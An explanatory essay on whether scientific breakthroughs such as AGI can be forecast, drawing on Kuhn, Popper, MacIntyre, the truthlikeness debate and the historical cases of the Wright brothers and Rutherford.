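# Can scientific breakthroughs be anticipated? How to judge claims about when one will come

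## The claim that breakthroughs cannot be dated, and the terms needed to judge it

A scientific breakthrough is a discovery or invention that lets people do something nobody previously knew how to do. Governments, companies and researchers often want to know when one will come. Some forecasters give a year or a probability. Others argue that nobody can predict the date, because a breakthrough depends on an idea that no one has had yet. Much of the recent argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

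The case against dating a breakthrough starts with the lack of a plan to measure progress against. A bridge builder has a plan that lists every span, so the builder can count the finished ones, call the work 40% done and estimate the opening day from the pace so far. Researchers seeking a breakthrough don't know whether they need one more insight or twenty, or whether each will take a week or a century, so they can't tell what share of the work is done.

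Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on a discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, applies this to AI. It lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first:

- planning tasks that contain other tasks
- learning continually after training ends
- learning from video
- learning from few examples
- coping with what the training data did not cover
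- reliability

Bouchard thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made no progress on any of them. AGI would then have to wait until all of them are solved, and progress in basic science is hard to predict. Bouchard calls it "completely forlorn" to guess whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away, and says nobody has ever correctly predicted anything like this, except maybe by luck.

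### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments of this kind tend to run three statements together:

- There is no partial progress before a breakthrough. A field has the idea or it does not.
- There is partial progress, but nobody can measure it beforehand.
- Nobody can forecast the date.

Showing that progress toward a breakthrough is absent or invisible does not show that nobody can forecast its date, though people usually argue as if it did. Radioactive decay is a counterexample. A radioactive atom gives no sign of when it will decay, and one that has lasted a million years is no nearer to decaying than one of the same isotope that formed this morning. According to quantum theory, nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay. Physicists nevertheless know the half-lives of many isotopes. A half-life is the time in which half of a large sample decays. If an isotope has a half-life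 of ten years, each of its atoms has a 50% chance of decaying within ten years, 75% within twenty and 87.5% within thirty. This forecast covers a wide range of dates, but anybody with a sample and a detector can test it.

The atom makes no partial progress at all, so it is an even harder case than hidden progress. An old-fashioned light bulb is a closer example of hidden progress. Its filament thins with every hour of use, unseen by the owner, yet a manufacturer who has burned a thousand such bulbs to failure can say how long one usually lasts. Progress can also be visible without making the finish date predictable. Anyone can see that a bridge is half built, but if the money has run out, nobody can say when it will open.

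The physicist and the manufacturer, though, can make forecasts because they have watched huge numbers of near-identical objects, while penicillin was discovered only once. The atom example therefore shows only that an unmeasurable distance does not by itself rule out a forecast. A forecaster still has to find past cases similar enough to supply a rate, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that such cases exist.

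"Nobody can forecast the date" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can name the year, which is usually true but not very interesting. The stronger claim is that nobody can give probabilities for different periods that are more accurate than a blind guess.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm shift

People who think that breakthroughs come without warning often call them "paradigm shifts", a phrase that goes back to Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as its model of what to work on and what a solution looks like. He also used it more broadly, for all the theories, methods and standards that come with such a model.

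Most research takes the paradigm for granted, and Kuhn called this normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that it resembles doing a crossword, because the solver expects a reasonable chance of success using familiar methods. Occasionally a result violates what the paradigm led researchers to expect, which Kuhn called an anomaly. Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away, but some undermine normal science, for instance by casting doubt on a widely used instrument. When researchers widely lose confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis. If the community then replaces the paradigm, the change is called a paradigm shift.

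Kuhn wrote in his book that the switch between paradigms cannot happen a step at a time and must occur "all at once". He was describing how a scientist comes to see the world through a new theory, much as a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit, so the line does not rule out partial progress toward a discovery. Whole communities still convert slowly, and Copernicus's theory won few converts for almost a century after his death.

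Kuhn's history contains plenty of partial progress toward discoveries, including that of oxygen. Chemists of the 1770s believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy, recording his conviction that this theory was wrong somewhere and that burning bodies absorb part of the air. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas that heated red oxide of mercury gives off, and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was common air with less phlogiston than usual. By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Chemists had made progress over those five years, but an outsider in 1773 could not have counted the first piece because it was in a sealed note. This history fits far better with the claim that progress exists but nobody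 can measure it than with the claim that there is none.

Kuhn concluded instead that historians cannot date such a discovery exactly, even afterwards. Discovery means recognising both that something is there and what it is, so oxygen was discovered between 1774 and 1777 or shortly after, and any narrower date is arbitrary. The window for X-rays is much smaller, between 8 November and 28 December 1895. An uncertainty of three years hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades, provided the forecaster says beforehand which event will count as the discovery.

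"Paradigm" was a slippery word from the start. The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained in 1970 that Kuhn had used it in a wide variety of ways, and he wrote a postscript partly in reply. In AI people use it more loosely still. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967
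- modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, around 2010
- the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before they answer, in 2024

Most of this fits Kuhn's idea of a revolution badly. In a Kuhnian revolution, researchers reject part of what their field believed, whereas a chatbot of 2026 uses nearly everything on the list at once. AI researchers usually mean something closer to what the economist Giovanni Dosi called a "technological paradigm", which is a model of a technology and the problems engineers work on within that model, such as raising computing capacity.

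People who say that AGI "needs a new paradigm" may have changes of different sizes in mind. Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back LLMs and a future AGI would share an ancestor. He says that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be an LLM, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. A forecaster has no reason to assume that these two changes would take the same amount of time.

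### Yudkowsky's argument about distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, set out an influential version of the claim in 2017. Some people wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. He replied that they would never get a sign that everyone accepted, because being far from a solution feels the same as being close to one to the people working on it.

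Yudkowsky argued that when experts say something is fifty years away, they are mostly reporting that they don't see how to do it. They say this whether it is really fifty years away or only two (his examples are powered flight and nuclear energy). To know that AGI is decades away, researchers would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find. They are unlikely to know this until they have found all the pieces. The next breakthrough won't help much, because they still won't know how many more they need.

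Yudkowsky gave two reasons why most researchers are worse placed to date a breakthrough than they think. The date depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, and a typical researcher knows less than they do. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have today, and tools can improve quickly. He reckoned that by 2017 a single graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

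Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one person named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent system had scored 50 to 60%, and within months researchers had reported scores of up to 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had not based its forecasts on a working model of progress. One panel is weak evidence for that, and the Winograd prediction had not been proved wrong when he wrote, so at least one expert had made a specific forecast with a sensible margin.

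Yudkowsky denied that outsiders can confidently predict a breakthrough decades ahead. He allowed that someone inside the leading project may see it coming in the last months, and that confident predictions are sometimes possible a year or two ahead. People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat his claim.

If he is right that researchers are equally likely to say "I don't see how to do this" whether AGI is near or far, then hearing them say it should not change anyone's estimate. In practice the two likelihoods probably differ a little. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers would say it 90% of the time when the solution is thirty years away and 70% of the time when it is three years away. A forecaster who initially thought the two dates equally likely should then raise the probability of thirty years from 50% to about 56%. The statement is therefore some evidence for a long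 wait, but far too little to justify confidence in one.

A good forecast is also possible when a breakthrough always seems equally far away. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty after every failure, including the last one before the 1. The player can nevertheless say correctly that the chance of finishing within the next twenty rolls is about 64%, but only because the die has a known number of sides. AGI is hard to forecast because nobody knows the equivalent number, not because it keeps seeming equally far away.

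### One premise, two opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who were confident that AGI was distant, and he added that he was not claiming to know that it was imminent. He and Nate Soares took the same position on the website for their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that a breakthrough might come tomorrow or take another ten years, and that not knowing when it will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off. They want the world to react soon because of how bad they think the outcome would be and how little warning they expect, not because they predict a particular date.

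Bouchard starts from nearly the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. The essay on unsolved problems calls guessing forlorn, yet also concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) goes further, putting the chance at well under 0.1%. Such a confident forecast cannot come from the premise that nobody can predict basic science. It rests on Bouchard's judgment that LLMs have serious weaknesses and that research on them is moving slowly. That judgment may be right, but readers should test it as a claim about partial progress. When a critic asked why a new method could not go from first paper to AGI in seven years, Bouchard cited an intuition from watching progress in AI.

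If nobody can tell how far away a breakthrough is, that alone gives no reason to think it is close or far away.

This matters for AI because many forecasts extrapolate from the recent progress of LLMs, while critics say that LLMs lack an idea that no amount of further growth will supply. In May 2026 Alexander was still answering people who argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and so is too distant to worry about. He accepted for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, and still put the chance of getting one within three to five years at 25%.

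### The checks, in order

Anyone who meets a confident claim about the date of a breakthrough, or a confident claim that there can be no date, can put these questions to it:

1. Does an argument from principle rule out prediction? If it does, does it rule out probabilities for the date, or only a description of the idea?
2. Did the experts in the famous historical examples really say what people now quote, and which cases do the usual lists leave out?
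3. If somebody says that a field is 80% of the way there, what is the whole, and who measured it?
4. Before similar discoveries, was there any sign that an informed observer could have read at the time?
5. How often have breakthroughs of this kind happened, and what counts as the same kind?
6. How often has a new method pushed a technology well above its previous trend?
7. For AI, what do the trend lines measure, and how much time should a forecaster add for an idea that may be missing?

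## Deciding whether prediction is impossible in principle

The best-known argument that nobody can predict future knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. His target was what he called historicism: theories, Marxism among them, that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the next stage of history. In the preface he wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted all such theories "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

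1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions in the way physics does.
5. So historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

For anyone trying to date a breakthrough, the important claim is that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history, and the last two steps matter mainly to social theorists. Popper found the claim about prediction convincing in itself. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest gives the internet as an example in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, arguing that anyone who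 had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper admitted that this short version was not a proof. He said he had one elsewhere, and he eventually published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). It is meant to show that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it gets its answer only after the event. Popper also applied this to whole societies of predictors, which answers the objection that one scientist might foresee what another will find.

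Suppose a programmer sets a computer to calculate the millionth decimal digit of pi. The computer can't output the digit early, because it has to calculate it first. But the programmer may know to the second when the calculation will finish. Popper's reasoning applies to what the result will be, and he needed a further argument to show that nobody can predict when it will arrive.

People often know when they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. NASA launched the New Horizons probe in January 2006 to fly past Pluto in July 2015. Planetary scientists therefore knew for nine years when they would see Pluto's surface up close, yet the young plains of nitrogen ice in the pictures still surprised many of them. A sceptic can fairly object that this discovery needed a long flight but no new idea. Still, the example shows that "we cannot predict the growth of knowledge" can mean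 either that we cannot predict what we will learn or that we cannot predict when we will learn it. Popper's argument supports only the first claim.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. People can still work out when many particular programs will stop. A research field may resemble a program whose stopping time nobody can work out, but Turing's proof does not show that it does.

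Popper also limited his conclusion. He wrote that an economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions, and that his argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. Because the date of a breakthrough depends so heavily on new knowledge, he would presumably have said that it cannot be predicted, but his argument does not show that such a prediction is impossible.

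### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

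The argument that describing a future invention amounts to inventing it only works where the idea is the hard part. Physicists have been able to describe a fusion power station for more than half a century, but nobody has yet built one that sells electricity. Someone can therefore predict the first one without contradicting himself.

The Stone Age speaker also got into trouble because he described how the wheel works. He could have said that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes ten. His friend would have understood this, and they could have bet on it. A cart would settle the bet, and a set of rollers might too. Similarly, people could talk about "a machine that flies" for centuries before anyone knew how to build or steer one.

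Governments have written such descriptions into law. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree, without knowing what the method would be. Astronomers looked for one in the positions of the moon and stars, and other people proposed better clocks. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, a watch by the clockmaker John Harrison kept time more than accurately enough to meet the standard. Anyone in 1714 could have estimated when a method would meet that standard, or how likely it was to happen, without knowing how to design the watch.

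Some discoveries have no such description beforehand. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, but nobody in 1890 could have predicted when that would happen, because nobody was asking a question that radioactivity would answer. MacIntyre is right about cases like this. AGI is different because forecasters define it by the work it would do.

A defender of MacIntyre could still object that a description of the goal gives a forecaster an event to predict but no evidence about when it will happen. Working out the date of the flying machine from the engineering would require the missing details. That is true, but a forecaster can use other evidence, such as how many people are working on the problem, how fast engines are getting lighter, or how long similar inventions took. This evidence may turn out to be poor. We would have to check the historical record to find out, because an argument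 about the meaning of "wheel" can't settle it.

### Certain prediction and probabilities

Most serious forecasts of a breakthrough give probabilities, such as a 30% chance by a certain year. Popper and MacIntyre attacked the stronger claim to know what is coming.

Their arguments do limit which probabilities a forecaster can give. A forecaster in 1714 could not have given a probability for every possible solution to the longitude problem, because nobody can list ideas that nobody has had. The list would have needed an entry for "something else", and the forecaster would have had little idea how likely that was. But the forecaster could have given a probability for each decade up to 1800 and for "later or never", which together cover every possible date. Those probabilities might have been bad, but the forecaster could have written them down without knowing what the solution would be, and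 people could later have checked them against what happened.

Popper would probably have disliked this use of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) calls his hostility to treating probability as a measure of belief deep and largely unjustified. But his argument about self-prediction gives no reason to reject a forecast that a breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening.

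In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper also noted that a prediction can influence the event it predicts, which does bear directly on dates. He named this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. Investors who believe a forecast that a breakthrough is five years away may bring it forward by funding the work, while a funding agency that believes it is a century away may delay it by cutting the budget. This makes forecasting harder, but a forecaster can try to allow for it, as a pollster can allow for voters who read polls.

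### Kuhn on progress without a goal

Anyone who claims to be part of the way to a breakthrough assumes that there is a destination. Kuhn denied that science as a whole has one. In the last chapter of his book, he compared science with evolution as Darwin described it, which had no goal set by God or nature. Many of Darwin's readers found this the hardest part to accept. Kuhn suggested that science, too, develops from primitive beginnings but not toward any goal.

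His reason was that a new paradigm changes which problems matter and what scientists accept as a solution, so no single scale applies to the whole history. In his 1969 postscript, he agreed that science has become better at solving puzzles, with Newton's mechanics improving on Aristotle's and Einstein's on Newton's. But he could not find a steady direction in their accounts of what the world consists of. He thought Einstein's general relativity was, in some important respects, closer to Aristotle's physics than either was to Newton's.

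If Kuhn is right that science has no end point, we can't say what fraction of the way a field has come. A historian can still say how much the field has achieved since 1700, perhaps by counting the puzzles it has solved, but there is no total to compare that with. Saying that "physics is 80% complete" therefore makes no more sense than saying how far evolution has progressed toward a final species.

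Evolution has no goal, but animals have evolved powered flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. A biologist can define flight by what it does and ask when each group achieved it. The biologist sets the goal, as Parliament did for longitude. Kuhn's point therefore counts against claims about how much of nature science has understood, but much less against claims about goals that people set for themselves.

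### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Many philosophers disagree with Kuhn and hold that science aims at the truth. They have to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Simple cases look obvious. The sun has eight planets, so "nine planets" is false, but it seems much closer to the truth than "nine billion planets". Popper needed a general account because he thought even our best scientific theories are probably false, and replacing one false theory with another is progress toward the truth only if the new one is closer to it.

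He offered a definition in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Take everything that follows logically from a theory. The true consequences are its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B in either of two cases:

- A has all of B's true consequences and some more, without any additional false ones.
- A lacks some of B's false consequences and has no new ones, without losing any true ones.

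In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently published proofs that this definition fails for false theories. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short version in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, which a weather forecast can illustrate. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold" is false. Someone might try to improve it by adding a truth, making it "cold and rainy". The new forecast has an extra true consequence, that it is rainy, but also an extra false one, that it is both cold and rainy. Adding a truth to any false theory has the same effect, because the new truth combines with a falsehood already in the theory.

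Removing a falsehood fails too. The forecast "cold and still" implies "if it is cold, it is still", but "cold" alone does not. Logicians count an if-then sentence as true whenever its first half is false, and here it is not cold, so dropping "still" also loses a true consequence.

Under Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, no false theory can be closer to the truth than any other false theory, as Miller (1977) states in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, also credits John Harris with this result and restates it as the claim that a theory can be closer to the truth than a rival only if it contains no false sentences. On this definition, "nine planets" is no closer to the truth than "nine billion".

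The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that comparing theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would let anyone improve a false theory by adding any claim whatever. For example, "there are nine planets, and they all consist of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Agassi (1981), Popper accepted the refutation but still held the idea of closeness to the truth in general terms.

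### Miller's weather example

Tichý suggested the simpler method of listing the basic features of a situation and counting a theory's errors about them. Suppose again that the truth is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A, it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one error. According to theory B, it is cold, dry and still, which is three errors, so A is closer to the truth.

Miller replied by describing the same weather in different words. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words can describe every state of the weather that the old ones can.

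| | Ordinary description | Errors | Miller's description | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is wrong about the heat but right about the rain and wind, so it gets both matches wrong, heat with rain and heat with wind. Theory B is wrong about all three, so its errors cancel and it gets both matches right. In ordinary words, A is two-thirds right and B is not right at all, but in Miller's words these scores are reversed. Which theory counts as "two-thirds of the way to the truth" therefore depends on the choice of words, even though the weather and the theories stay the same.

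Logic doesn't make "rainy" a simple word and "Minnesotan" an artificial compound, though the distinction seems natural. Somebody who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is the same kind of compound. If the ordinary words are better, it must be for some reason other than logic.

### Replies to Miller

Some philosophers think that some vocabularies are privileged because their words pick out genuine features of nature, while other vocabularies group things arbitrarily. David Armstrong held that developed science tells us which features are genuine, so our best guess would come from fundamental physics. Britton likewise argues in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* that any solution needs a substantive theory of what properties are.

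This gives little help at the frontier of research, although it fits how most people think about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with nearly the same example, in which an investigator learns only that it is raining. If the ordinary vocabulary is the right one, A is now at least as close to the truth as B. The two theories agree about the heat and A is right about the rain, so B can at best tie with A, which happens if the air is still.

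In Miller's vocabulary, however, B may be closer to the truth, as the table shows. An investigator who doesn't yet know which features are genuine can't use the rain to judge which theory is closer. Researchers are often in that position before a breakthrough, because they still have to find the right concepts.

Tichý himself answered in 1978 that descriptions in the two vocabularies do not mean the same thing. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one feature, while in Miller's they differ in all three. If a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it, then the translation fails and there is no contradiction. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth survive translation. But rejecting it has a serious drawback, because two people could make equivalent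 guesses on the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

Eyre (2024) gives a more practical reply in *Corroboration and uncertainty*. He points out that a meteorologist would ask how hot, rainy and windy it is, and how accurate the measurements are. He replaces the yes-or-no features with numbers, so that a typical hot day scores 1 and a typical cold day −1, and does the same for rain and wind. "Minnesotan" becomes the heat score times the rain score, and "Arizonan" the heat score times the wind score. An error in temperature now causes errors in both of Miller's quantities, so counting them separately would count one mistake several times. Once Eyre corrects for this, A has a misfit of 4 and B a misfit of 12 in both vocabularies.

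Eyre assumes that errors in heat, rain and wind are equal in size and independent. He concedes that a different assumption would reverse the ranking. His reply still favours the ordinary vocabulary, but it does so because of how instruments go wrong, which people can check. This works well for weather stations but is less useful for a theory that nobody has yet formulated, since nobody knows what to measure.

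One can also do without numbers. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) argues that "closer to the truth" is a useful comparison even if nobody can construct a measure of it, and that the history of science makes little sense without the comparison. This seems reasonable, since a person can know that one town is nearer than another without knowing the distance to either, but it doesn't help someone who wants a percentage.

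### When a practical goal escapes the problem

Miller's example depends on having no reason to prefer one list of features to another. A practical goal often provides one. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate cares about rain, so a forecast that gets the rain wrong is no more useful to the farmer if it is right about whether the weather is "Minnesotan." Navigators after 1714 cared about the error in a ship's longitude. A method that was wrong by one degree was closer to Parliament's standard than one that was wrong by three, and redescribing the error would not have made a ship less likely to hit rocks.

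Goals of this kind have a starting value and a target for a quantity that users care about. If people also agree on the scale, being a given fraction of the way there means having made that fraction of the improvement users want. That fraction may be a poor guide to how much work or time remains.

Progress toward a goal with many parts can be measured only if people agree on how to count the parts. Bouchard's list of obstacles to AGI has six entries. If researchers solved three, someone could call that halfway. Someone else could split one of the unsolved entries, such as reliability, into five separate problems, making it three out of ten. Neither list is wrong, so to choose between 50% and 30%, people would have to say what the parts are for and how much each one matters.

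Dates are safer than fractions here because changing the vocabulary can change how close a false theory seems to the truth, but not whether a description is true. If the first hot, rainy and windy day of the year falls on 9 June, the first hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan day also falls on 9 June.

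## Checking the historical examples

Arguments from principle do not rule out a dated forecast, but such forecasts might still have a record of failure. People who think so usually cite two examples. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that power from atoms was "moonshine", but a nuclear reactor was running nine years later. Yudkowsky used both examples in 2017, and the philosopher Toby Ord repeated them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival.

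Ord concluded from these stories only that a confident dismissal by an eminent scientist is a reason to doubt a technology, but not a reason to bet our lives against it. Other people take the stories to show that experts can't see a breakthrough coming even when they are about to make it themselves. Whether the stories support this stronger claim depends on what Wright and Rutherford said, and on what anyone could have measured at the time.

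### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The famous prediction comes from Wilbur Wright's own memory, seven years later. In November 1908, when he was already a celebrity, he told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, on the site Today in Science History, quotes him as adding that he had distrusted himself ever since, which sounds like a modest joke from a man accepting an honour.

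The number also changes from one account to another. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* gives Wilbur's prediction as "not within our lifetime", and says that Orville remembered it as "not within a thousand years". Time prints the thousand years as Wilbur's own words. The accounts agree that Wilbur was gloomy in August 1901, but the times they give differ by a factor of twenty.

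*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 blog post replying to Ord and Yudkowsky, offers three other explanations. Wright may have invented the remark to make his success seem more impressive. He may have unintentionally embellished it over the years. Or he may have said it at the time, but out of frustration rather than as a forecast.

Wilbur had reason to be frustrated. The brothers had designed their gliders from tables of air pressure published by the German engineer Otto Lilienthal. According to the tables, their 1900 glider should have carried a man in a wind of about 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted at 3°, but it needed about 25 miles an hour and nearly 20°. Their 1901 glider had almost twice the wing area and should have lifted 240 pounds, pilot included, in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, but it could not lift even its own 100 pounds. It also sometimes swung the wrong way when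 Wilbur tried to turn, which he had not expected and could not explain. *What Dreams We Have*, a National Park Service history of the brothers in Dayton, places the gloomy prediction on the journey home.

The brothers reached Dayton on 22 August, and on 18 September Wilbur sounded much more optimistic in a lecture to engineers in Chicago. The printed version, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), divides the difficulties of flight into three: building wings, supplying power, and balancing and steering. The first two were already solved to some extent. Once somebody worked out the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", because everything else was minor. Wilbur revised the text before it was printed that December, so he may not have used those exact words in September. Still, he made this signed public statement within months of the private remark, and it does not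 repeat the figure of fifty years.

He even estimated the engine the machine would need. He thought 6 horsepower at a weight of 100 pounds would probably be enough, and noted that several builders had already made engines with half that weight per horsepower. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced him, said the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier to 10 by 1901. Chanute concluded only that there was "some hope" of flying eventually.

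### How the Wrights closed the gap

By his own measurements, Wright's glider had about a third of the lift he had calculated. In the printed lecture he gave four likely causes:

- Their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high.
- The standard figure for air pressure on a flat surface, which the English engineer John Smeaton had published in the 18th century, was at least 20% too large.
- Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at 3° was nearly 50% too large.
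- Two wings, one above the other, lift a little less than the same area in a single wing.

Lift is proportional to the square of the wind speed, so the gauge error alone would explain a loss of about a quarter. The first three errors combined reduce the expected lift to about 40% of the calculated figure, and the fourth brings it closer to the one-third that he observed. Wright could therefore explain nearly the whole gap on paper within months of despairing.

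He had partly blamed the wrong man, though. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from that autumn, he noted that the astronomer Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had measured Smeaton's coefficient at about 0.0032 instead of 0.005. He also described a plan to test Lilienthal's figures by fixing a curved wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel lying on its side. They would be sized so that, if Lilienthal was right, they would balance in a wind and the wheel would stay still. The wheel turned when the brothers mounted it on a bicycle and rode through Dayton as fast as they could.

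The wheel could show that something was wrong but not what, so the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end. Wright told Chanute that the first rough apparatus gave such promising measurements that they had decided to build a better one for making tables. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they tried some 200 wing shapes in October and November 1901, then carefully tested 38, each at 45 angles. By mid-December they had found that Lilienthal's tables were largely right and Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. They had also misapplied the tables by using them for wings with different proportions from Lilienthal's.

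In 1902 the Wrights built a glider from the new tables, with longer and narrower wings, and it lifted about as much as they had calculated. They fixed the reversed turns by adding a tail and then making it movable. That autumn they made hundreds of glides. After adding an engine and propellers, they made four powered flights on 17 December 1903, of 120, 175, 180 and 852 feet, according to American Heritage. The longest lasted 59 seconds. The machine could not yet make a turn, and the brothers did not have one that could circle and stay up for half an hour until October 1905, according to an American Heritage article on Wilbur's later flights in Europe. A forecaster betting on "flight" in 1901 would have needed to specify which of these events would settle the bet.

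### A second forecast by Wright

After the first flights, Wright made another prediction, which people rarely quote. He said that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He stood by this in a later letter to Chanute, before the outcome was known, so for this prediction we don't have to rely on his memory. In the same letter he teased three aviation enthusiasts who had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months, which it still had not done after two years.

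The three enthusiasts were plainly too optimistic about France, and Wright was probably too pessimistic. The first French powered machine flew in late October 1906, nearly three years after the Wrights, according to a history on Dayton History Books. Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre near Paris in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. Wright could have replied that none of these flights was independent of his work. French builders had copied his 1902 glider from Chanute's descriptions, and one of them reported in 1904 that his copy performed like the original.

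This case is more informative than the fifty-year example. Wright knew more about the problem than anyone alive and had already solved it, yet he seems to have misjudged how long others would take. His rivals misjudged it in the opposite direction, so it would be hard to draw a rule such as "experts are too cautious" from this case.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford helped to discover that atoms contain energy. In 1903 he and the chemist Frederick Soddy argued that all atoms, not only radioactive ones, hold an enormous store of it. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, adds that they already suggested this energy might keep the sun burning. But according to *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from the early 1920s, Rutherford doubted that people could tame the atom enough to extract its energy.

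In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed, and the machine used much more energy than it released. Rutherford said so at a scientific meeting in September 1933. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reprints the report of the meeting from *The Times*, in which he calls the method a poor and inefficient way of producing energy and says that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine".

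He was right about protons, and firing them at a target like this is still a hopeless way to run a power station. If he meant that no other method would work either, he was wrong. The report can be read both ways, and the short quotation people repeat leaves out the mention of protons.

Rutherford may not have meant it. The historian John Jenkin argues that he knew neutrons might release the energy and talked the idea down in public because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives this some support. During the First World War, Rutherford said he was not eager for anyone to learn how to speed up the release of atomic energy until the world had learned to live in peace. By the 1930s he knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would speed up the release, but he knew of no such supply and said the prospect did "not look very promising". A reader of the physics blog objected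 that ambitious scientists rarely suppress a great discovery. The objection is fair, and Rutherford's doubts in the 1920s are what one would expect from an honest sceptic.

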